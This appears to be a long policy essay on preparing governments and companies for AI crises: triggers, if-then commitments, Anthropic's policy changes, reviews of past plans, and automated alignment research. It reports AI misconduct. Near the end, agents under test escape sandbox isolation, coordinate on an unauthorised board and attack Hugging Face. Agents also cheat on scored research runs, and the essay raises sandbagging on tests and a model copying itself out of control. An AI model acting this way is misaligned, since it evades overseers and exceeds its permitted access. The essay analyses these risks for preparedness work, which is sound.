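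Rating everything on five criteria could take one person more than 9,000 judgements. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that language models might make some of these judgements once researchers have checked them against experts. That check is essential because models judged AI safety proposals poorly in *TASTE*.

### When a response needs everything at once

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at the same time. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each one working, its chance of having all 12 would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. These scenarios could need even more capabilities, because the team has not rated the other 52.

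Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only part of such a set of capabilities may effectively be no better off than one with none of them. This is a problem for laws that require AI companies to report dangerous incidents, such as the California law in force since January 2026, because they depend on somebody in government being able to act on the reports.

It is also a problem for ranking capabilities one at a time. If a government can afford only six of the 12, buying the six with the highest counts might not help at all in these scenarios. The government might do better to spend the money on crises where a partial response works, or on preventing loss of control. But "necessary" is a yes-or-no rating, and a response that lacks one capability might still save many lives.

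At the other extreme, in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 was indispensable or decisive. Emergency powers may help little against a danger that looks like success until late on.

### Weights and costs

The pilot gives every scenario the same weight, so, as in the comparison of strategies, a type of crisis counts for more if the library has more versions of it. Suppose a planner adds three more versions of the hacking scenario to the invented table and gives each the same ratings as the original. The cut-off then looks better under the no-regret rule, where its count rises from 2 out of 4 to 5 out of 7, but worse under the insurance rule, where its count falls from 1 out of 4 to 1 out of 7.

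Mengesha and colleagues respond by declaring the axes openly so that others can see what shaped the library and build a different one. Planners could also recalculate the counts with equal weight for each threat class, then with one class removed at a time. A capability that ranks near the top every time would be a safer choice.

As a partial check, the team compared its library of scenarios with the British government's five worlds for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the worlds, and Slow Burn was the only world in which most of them could not. This was a rough first attempt, but it suggests the results don't depend on expecting one particular future.

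The pilot also doesn't include a budget, which Davis considered essential. A telephone line and a billion-dollar monitoring system would both get the lowest side-effect rating if their only downsides were the money and effort required. The method therefore gives a rough order of priority but doesn't show how much to spend on each capability.

### Plans for one kind of crisis

Other researchers plan in depth for a single threat. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, follow an incident from detection through escalation to containment. They found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control,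 tracking of computing power, protection for whistleblowers, and escalation procedures that developers rehearse. In October 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, argued for a dedicated response plan and outlined how to begin one.

Studying one type of incident in depth can reveal distinctions that a broad table misses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An emergency response would come too late for the second kind, so governments have to invest beforehand in reducing the number of systems an AI could attack. A single rating for "loss of control" would hide the fact that a cut-off might work in the first kind but be useless in the second.

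A plan for one threat can also settle who signs the shutdown order, which law allows it and how hospitals keep running afterwards. However, the people writing it have no reason to ask whether the same money would help in a pandemic. Governments could use the broad method to choose a few capabilities, then write detailed plans for those.

Governments would also need to know which capabilities they already have, because the pilot describes what crises demand, not what any particular country can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers criteria for rating countries, which include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether the country has held an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real incident since 2024. These criteria are easy to check, but a country could meet most of them with a document and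 one short exercise. A better test would be to measure how long officials take to reach the cloud companies in an unannounced drill.

### Deciding when to build

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately don't specify when a government should invest in each capability, because the date would depend partly on how soon a crisis might come, and they were trying to avoid that sort of prediction. They accept that this omission is a limitation.

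The omission matters most for capabilities that take a long time to build. Officials could name a lead agency in a week, but it might take years to create a legal power to shut down data centres, train staff to use it and protect hospitals that rely on those centres. If officials wait for clear evidence of danger before starting on either, the shutdown power may not be ready in time, even if the agency is.

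## Signposts and triggers: deciding in advance when to change course

Planners who can't predict when a crisis will come can tie their actions to a condition instead of a date. They choose a signpost, such as the length of task that AI can complete without help, and a trigger, the value at which they start an agreed action. A government might decide to start building backup systems for hospitals once AI agents can work unsupervised for a week.

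### Adaptive pathways in Dutch flood planning

Dutch water planners don't know how fast the sea will rise, and a large flood barrier takes many years to plan and build. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method for this kind of problem, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each measure, find the condition at which it stops doing its job.
2. List the measures that could take over at that point, and note which choices rule out others.
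3. Draw the possible routes. The result looks like a metro map, with measures as lines and stations where planners can change from one to another.
4. Choose a route to begin with, and take cheap steps now that keep the other routes open.
5. Monitor the condition, and start the next measure early enough to finish it before the current one fails.

The Maeslant barrier, which opened in 1997, has two huge gates that can close the shipping channel to Rotterdam. Engineers designed it to cope with about 50 cm of sea-level rise. The sea would take about 170 years to rise that far at 3 mm a year, but 50 years at 10 mm a year. Planners who disagree about the rate can still agree that the barrier will need to be supplemented or replaced by the time the sea has risen 50 cm. The other figures in this table are invented.

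| Measure | Works until the sea has risen | Time to prepare | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing barrier | 50 cm | Already built | Any measure below |
| Existing barrier plus higher dikes behind it | 80 cm | 15 years | A stronger barrier, or a dam |
| Stronger barrier | 150 cm | 20 years | A dam |
| Permanent dam with locks for ships | 250 cm | 25 years | Nothing on this list |

Suppose planners want the stronger barrier next. If the sea rises 6 mm a year, it will rise 12 cm during the 20 years of preparation, so they have to start preparing when the rise reaches 38 cm. At 10 mm a year, they have to start at 30 cm. Until then, they can reserve the land the barrier would need. Raising the dikes first would postpone the bigger decision, but the country might then pay for both the dikes and the barrier.

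The rate of change still matters because it determines how early to start. But a planner who guessed 6 mm when the actual figure was 10 mm would be wrong by only 8 cm and have decades of measurements in which to notice. Planners for AI have much less time to notice a mistake.

### Working out when to start

Many measures of AI grow by doubling. If an indicator doubles every *d* months, it doubles *L*/*d* times in *L* months. Planners who need *L* months for preparation, including a safety margin, should therefore start at:

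Trigger = danger level × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

Suppose a government thinks AI becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, and it needs 12 months to prepare. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times during the preparation, so the government has to start preparing when AI can complete 20-hour tasks, one eighth of the danger level. If the length doubles every two months, it will double six times, so the government has to start at two and a half hours, one sixty-fourth of the danger level. If it waited until 20 hours in that case, it would have only six months to prepare.

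Such a speed-up has already happened. METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon was growing about threefold a year before 2024 and that METR estimated the pace at about tenfold in its 2026 update. At the faster pace, someone who needs a year to prepare would have to start when the horizon is a tenth of the danger level instead of a third, and someone who needs two years would have to start at a hundredth instead of a ninth. The article also forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so planners who adopted the lower trigger might start sooner than necessary.

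Nobody knows the danger level exactly either. If the true level is a quarter of what planners assumed, they lose two doublings of warning time, which is eight months if the indicator doubles every four months. Using several triggers is one way to handle both problems. Officials could draft a shutdown law, which costs little, when the indicator reaches one sixty-fourth of the assumed danger level, and wait until one eighth to start the expensive work on hospitals.

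### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fire when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to fire when there is (a missed alarm). Lowering the trigger's threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed one, acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, planners should act once the probability passes about 5%.

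Small error rates add up when people check often. A monthly test that gives a false alarm 2% of the time has a 70% chance of giving at least one in five years. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about 2%, if the errors are independent. However, a test that detects a real danger 80% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time. Waiting for the second result also takes a month, and an indicator that doubles every four months would grow by 19% in that time.

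Too many false alarms can also lead to missed alarms later. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Without steady funding, monitoring deteriorates into occasional checks that come too late to warn anyone. An AI that deliberately does badly on tests could also cause a missed alarm, however low the trigger is set.

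### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted triggers in the form of *if-then commitments*, which Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have specified safeguards in place. In one of Karnofsky's examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure its customers couldn't easily get that help. A company that couldn't do this would have to delay the model.

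People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. A sceptic who thinks models will never help with weapons expects never to have to act on it, while someone who thinks they will help next year gets a safeguard. As Mengesha and colleagues put it, tests then work as tripwires and don't have to be forecasts.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI separates "High" from "Critical" capabilities, and Google DeepMind sets alert levels meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical capability, to allow time to prepare. But the thresholds differ considerably between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

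A computer closes the Maeslant barrier when the forecast water level at Rotterdam reaches 3 metres above the national reference level, without waiting for an official to agree. At an AI company, by contrast, executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, what to do about it, and whether to change the rule.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections for some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop these protections.

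Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped its general promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also includes three promises that depend on competitors, mostly concerning "highly capable" models, those that could greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

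| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
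| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply if even one competitor were close behind and careless about safety, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and could not show that all its competitors were safe. Yet people most want somebody to slow down when the race is close and a competitor is careless.

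Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic (2026) adds that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

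The company also found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Time spent measuring should therefore be counted in *L*. If a trial takes four months and the indicator doubles in that time, the trigger has to be set half as high.

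Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first took a rather negative view of the new version. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause might have persuaded governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending a release probably would not. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Some people lost trust in the company because they had thought the old promise was binding.

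On reflection, Williams and Freund became more positive. The old policy had an escape clause, which by the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They had always doubted that the company would pause. Because keeping the promise would be so expensive, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 instead requires regular reports on overall risk, including from some models that the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise nobody will keep.

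The argument for honesty is reasonable, but the change means that Anthropic now starts with looser safeguards and needs a reason to tighten them, whereas it used to start with strict ones and need a reason to loosen them. Anthropic also removed an earlier threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It kept the later threshold, a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The trigger calculation suggests adding earlier thresholds rather than removing them, and Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 that this may be sensible.

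### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining threshold soon became relevant. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently in July 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

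| Date in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic decides that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces that the company has met the threshold |

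The August report came in two versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private one was less certain, putting the central estimate of the speed-up just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

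METR's assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The main measure was an Anthropic index that combines many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

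These figures make it likely that progress has sped up, but they can't show whether the speed-up is above or below two. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and its contribution alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly".

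Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but other companies and governments can't check them against the redacted evidence.

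Anthropic based its announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that this is compatible with the judgement a day earlier, which concerned a single model. The trigger calculation supports acting on an expectation, because a company that waits to observe the danger has no time left to prepare. But outsiders cannot test an expectation, so a company could also use one to postpone an announcement.

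It is less clear what the announcement triggers. In version 3.0, Anthropic attached several useful measures to this threshold, but not a delay. The measures include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, argues that the finding is more alarming than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times as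 much work.

With less extreme assumptions, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's best guess for the present is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. That is weak confirmation, since METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because people struggle to judge such things accurately.

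If AI is speeding up its own development, *d* will keep shrinking, and any trigger planners set using last year's growth will be too high. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.) A shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck.

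### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose two simpler triggers: AI that completes multiweek software projects alone, and AI that substantially automates over half of AI research. Anthropic's figures for 2026 come close to what these triggers describe, but each figure measures something slightly different.

| Anthropic's figure | How the company measured it | What it leaves out |
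|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Whether work that AI leads under human supervision counts as "substantially automated" |
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September | Share of contributions | Choosing experiments and interpreting results |
| Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024 | Amount of code added to the company's projects | Whether the code is as good or as concise as before |

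The 26% figure, from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is the closest match to RAND's second trigger, though it is only about half the required level. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which means it doubled at least every five or six weeks on average. At that rate, it would have passed 50% by early October. A share can't keep doubling for long, so growth had probably slowed by then. Even so, an organisation that needed a year to prepare and waited for 50% would have started much too late.

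The 90% figure, from an October securities filing, would easily pass RAND's test if writing code were the same as doing research. Kwa (2026) estimates what the eightfold increase in code means for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

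None of these figures tests the trigger for multiweek projects. To test it properly, evaluators need projects that take a skilled person several weeks, and must pay people to do them for comparison. They also have to decide how much human help a model can get and still count as working alone. By the time they finish, the next model may be out. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

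Sarma and colleagues recommend using several imperfect indicators together and updating them often, since annual assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. They consider AI companies best placed to track how much of their own research is automated, but expect them to be reluctant to share the results unless their competitors do too. Their triggers lead only to a rethink, so a government could make them more useful by naming the official who must respond and what that person must do within, say, 30 days.

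### The coordination gap

Even a perfect trigger at one company would not prepare the other organizations that would have to respond, a problem Mengesha calls the coordination gap. Companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and specify what the company itself will do, but if prevention fails, cloud providers, regulators, power companies and rival developers will also have to act. Many would be discussing the problem with each other for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

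The policies also treat each danger separately. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. This might not meet the company's definition of a catastrophe, but somebody would still have to find the model and decide whether to shut down the computers it was using. A cyberattack that disabled safety systems in biology laboratories would likewise involve more than one category of danger.

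Uncertainty about thresholds makes cooperation harder. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players could avoid a disaster if they contributed enough money between them. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. AI companies and governments that disagree about where the danger begins could hold back for the same reason.

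Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. An authority would publish crisis scenarios, and companies and government agencies would file plans that specify what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that ignored their own triggers could forfeit a financial bond. Other fields already have parts of such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.

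Companies have reason to resist because a published trigger limits their freedom and may help competitors. Plans on file can also go out of date, so the authority would have to test them in drills. But sharing plans is much less of a burden than pausing development, and a company can share them without falling behind.

The register would also show who has to start first. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, a company needs three months to secure its models, and a government needs 12 months to prepare its shutdown powers. The company can wait until the indicator reaches 59% of the danger level, but the government has to start at 12.5%. If the government waits for the company's announcement at 59%, the indicator will reach the danger level nine months before the shutdown powers are ready.

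## Checking old plans against what happened

Planners use triggers to change course while a plan is under way. A few years later, they can check which parts of it worked. This is worth doing even if the plan succeeded, because it may have succeeded by luck and the same people may rely on it again.

A review can follow these steps:

1. Find the plan as it stood when people adopted it, along with what they knew at the time. Later summaries tend to leave out the parts that turned out to be wrong.
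2. List each milestone and assumption separately.
3. Score each one as met, missed or too early to judge. If the plan gave no date or measure for a milestone, record that as a fault in the plan.
4. For each miss, ask what the planners could reasonably have known and whether they had prepared for being wrong.
5. Ask the same about the successes. An assumption that held only because nothing tested it may fail next time.

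The second step matters because a single result is weak evidence of how well a team planned. Suppose careful planners succeed 70% of the time and careless ones 40%, and a reviewer thinks a team is equally likely to be either. After one failure, the chance that the team was careless rises from 50% to 67%. Now suppose careful planners get 80% of their assumptions right and careless ones 50%. If the team got two of five assumptions right, the chance that it was careless is about 86%, provided the assumptions are independent.

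### Outcome bias

Reviewers know how things turned out, which makes it hard for them to judge a plan fairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

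Outcome bias may also affect decisions people have not yet made. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. If planners behave this way, they will neglect long shots, even though raising a plan's chance of success from 5% to 15% prevents as many failures as raising it from 80% to 90%.

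If planners write down and date their assumptions, a reviewer can compare them with what people knew at the time. Planners who gave each of ten assumptions an 80% chance should have expected about two to fail. Without a record, they may later believe they had doubted those two all along. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) similarly advises reviewers to consider what was known at the time and ask how people reached their decisions.

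### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

Britain's preparations before COVID-19 are unusually easy to review because a public inquiry obtained the old documents and questioned the people responsible. The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), concludes in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared in the world.

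Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) assumed that, at worst, half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. The government's 2019 risk assessment used similar figures for influenza, but its other scenario for a new infectious disease was thousands of times smaller:

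| Worst case in the 2019 assessment | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

COVID-19 fell into the gap between them. By June 2023, official figures recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease in Britain.

Scoring the assumptions separately shows that some were much more reasonable than others.

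| Assumption | What happened | What planners could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza is the greatest pandemic risk | A coronavirus struck first | Experts across the Western world agreed with this, and Hallett still does |
| Other new diseases will stay small | COVID-19 became a pandemic | The scenario copied the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although the government's advisers had declined to estimate anything beyond it |
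| Plans for influenza will adapt to other diseases | The government virtually abandoned the strategy | Officials had not worked out what adapting it would involve |
| Nobody can stop a new virus from spreading | The government improvised a lockdown to suppress it | The chief scientific adviser had asked for more thought about prevention in 2013 and 2014 |
| A national plan for SARS exists | The inquiry asked for it and never received one | Anyone could have asked to see it |

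SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. For that reason, Hallett rejects the claim by some witnesses and government departments that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Although nobody could have predicted the year or the exact virus, leaving out every large pandemic except influenza was a bad decision.

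The official who ran the risk assessments from 2016 said her office did not realistically have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. That may be true, in which case whoever set the office's budget shares the blame. But one more scenario, for a new disease that spreads as widely as influenza, would have covered most of what the assessments missed.

To check their own outcome bias, reviewers can ask what they would have concluded if something else had happened. If influenza had struck in 2020, the plan would have seemed well chosen, and few people would have noticed that it ignored other diseases. The lack of attention to prevention would have mattered either way. The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this was a significantly bigger mistake than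 planning for the wrong virus. (He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018.)

Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure partly on planners not anticipating that people without symptoms would spread the disease. But Hallett's table of past outbreaks lists infection without symptoms as widespread in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and not in SARS. Experience of influenza should therefore have made planners more alert to this risk, so the SARS scenario was probably more misleading.

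Hallett made ten recommendations. Governments should assess a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case, and consider how to prevent each emergency as well as how to respond. They should reassess their strategy and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the lessons of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. Hallett also recommended outside red teams, better data for use in emergencies, regular reports to legislatures, and one online archive of plans and exercise reports. A single senior ministerial committee should be in charge instead of a lead department, and an independent body should advise on preparedness.

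The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026. It drew on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, which the government held in autumn 2025 and describes as the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The full report was scheduled for winter 2026, about a year after the exercise, so the government seems to have missed Hallett's three-month target.

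### The AI safety plan of 2024

The AI safety community has no official plan to review in this way. In April 2026, one of its members tried to reconstruct the plan that many had been following. The first part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes it as three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through AI companies' voluntary if-then commitments. A less popular option was for one company to get many months ahead and spend its lead on safety.
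2. Develop AI that can double or triple research productivity, and find ways to align or control it. These methods could be improvised, as long as they worked on AI of that level.
3. Use the AI's work to find technical and policy solutions for more powerful systems. This step got the least attention, and many people hoped to "wing it".

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for conditional promises. It also assumed that people could not solve alignment in time without AI's help, that even fairly weak AI could be useful, and that people could define the problems clearly enough for AI to work on them. Its supporters therefore invested heavily in Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety methods for existing models. They also explored approaches that were not yet feasible, so that AI could work on them later.

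The author wrote this reconstruction very quickly and from memory, describing their own understanding of the plan in mid-2024. Memory is unreliable even for well-documented events. For example, the second part dates Anthropic's first safety policy to 2024, but the company published it in September 2023. One commenter objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had worked to keep different plans going. The reconstruction also gives no deadlines or probabilities, so a reviewer can't tell how much success the plan's supporters expected by 2026.

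### What fell short and what did better

The second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose author had helped write an early proposal for the companies' promises, concludes that such promises seem unlikely to hold. Other companies' policies were mostly looser than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later weakened its own. AI also progressed fast enough that the author could not rule out near-complete automation of coding by 2028. Ambitious research, such as work on how models function internally, had not produced major results. The American government had become openly hostile to AI safety, and much of the field's talent had moved to Anthropic.

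Only some of these are failures of the plan as the author describes it. Investing in Anthropic was part of the plan, so the concentration of talent there is a side effect of following it. The ambitious research was supposed to produce results once AI could do much of the work, so 2026 may be too early to judge it. The voluntary promises are the clearest failure, because they were the main way to gain time.

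Commenters mostly disputed the claim that the field did not exist outside Anthropic. One called it an exaggeration, since many safety organisations are not part of the company. Another thought it was false for policy, forecasting and public opinion but plausible for technical work. A third explained why it might hold for technical work, saying that many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models and that the big companies publish late or not at all. Commenters also argued about tone, because the author had called the American administration "exceedingly stupid". One reader thought insults would make it harder to win over the voters that any national agreement would need.

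The third part of *Have we already lost?* explains why the author still answers no. Improvised safety methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still fairly honest, and there had been no deliberate attempts to sabotage AI companies' work. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which made a plan that relied on a safety-minded company leading the race look more plausible. The author added that European governments might now be willing to oppose the United States if convinced of the danger.

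Some readers were unconvinced. One questioned whether models' good behaviour so far was a reason for optimism, because early scheming would have given Anthropic stronger evidence for slowing down. The same reader asked what European leaders could do, apart from the Netherlands refusing to supply chipmaking equipment.

The table scores the plan against evidence up to December 2026.

| Part of the plan | Evidence | Score |
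|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises buy time | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause | Missed |
| AI greatly speeds up research | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Met |
| People can align or control that AI | Improvised methods mostly worked, but agents got around their isolation in July | Mixed |
| People can define safety problems for AI to solve | AI agents reduced ten measurable failures in small models | Met for measurable problems |
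| AI's work leads to solutions for more powerful systems | Little evidence so far | Too early to judge |

The first two rows together are worse than either score suggests. The first step failed to gain any time, and the second left less of it, because AI that speeds up research also speeds up the development of more dangerous AI.

### AI agents as safety researchers

In two studies, Anthropic has tested whether AI can do useful safety research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the first, in which nine AI agents spent a total of 800 hours on one well-defined problem, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting model's performance and that of a model trained on correct answers.

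In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, in models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours.

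Each method had to do well on several tests, because its score was the geometric mean of the results. A geometric mean multiplies the results together, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, compared with 60% under an ordinary average. The agents never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor rejected any code that used them. Before getting a result, each agent had to write a description of its method that it could not change afterwards, which gives the same protection against hindsight as a dated plan.

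The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents didn't know about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

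The comparison favours the agents because each human idea got one attempt, with up to eight hours to prepare it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and refining the best methods that agents find. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded those runs.

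This is good evidence that AI can help once people have defined a problem and how to measure success. It is much weaker evidence that people can do both for the most important problems, such as detecting a scheming model. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because agents' mistakes could go unnoticed on harder problems, where success depends on human judgement. The plan's third step also depends on solving these harder problems.

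### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident can test an assumption that planners never thought to question. Evaluators commonly put each AI agent in a sandbox, a restricted computer environment, and assume it will stay isolated from other agents and outside systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in contact between 7 and 13 July. According to METR's summary, which an Argentine university reposted as *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an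 unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

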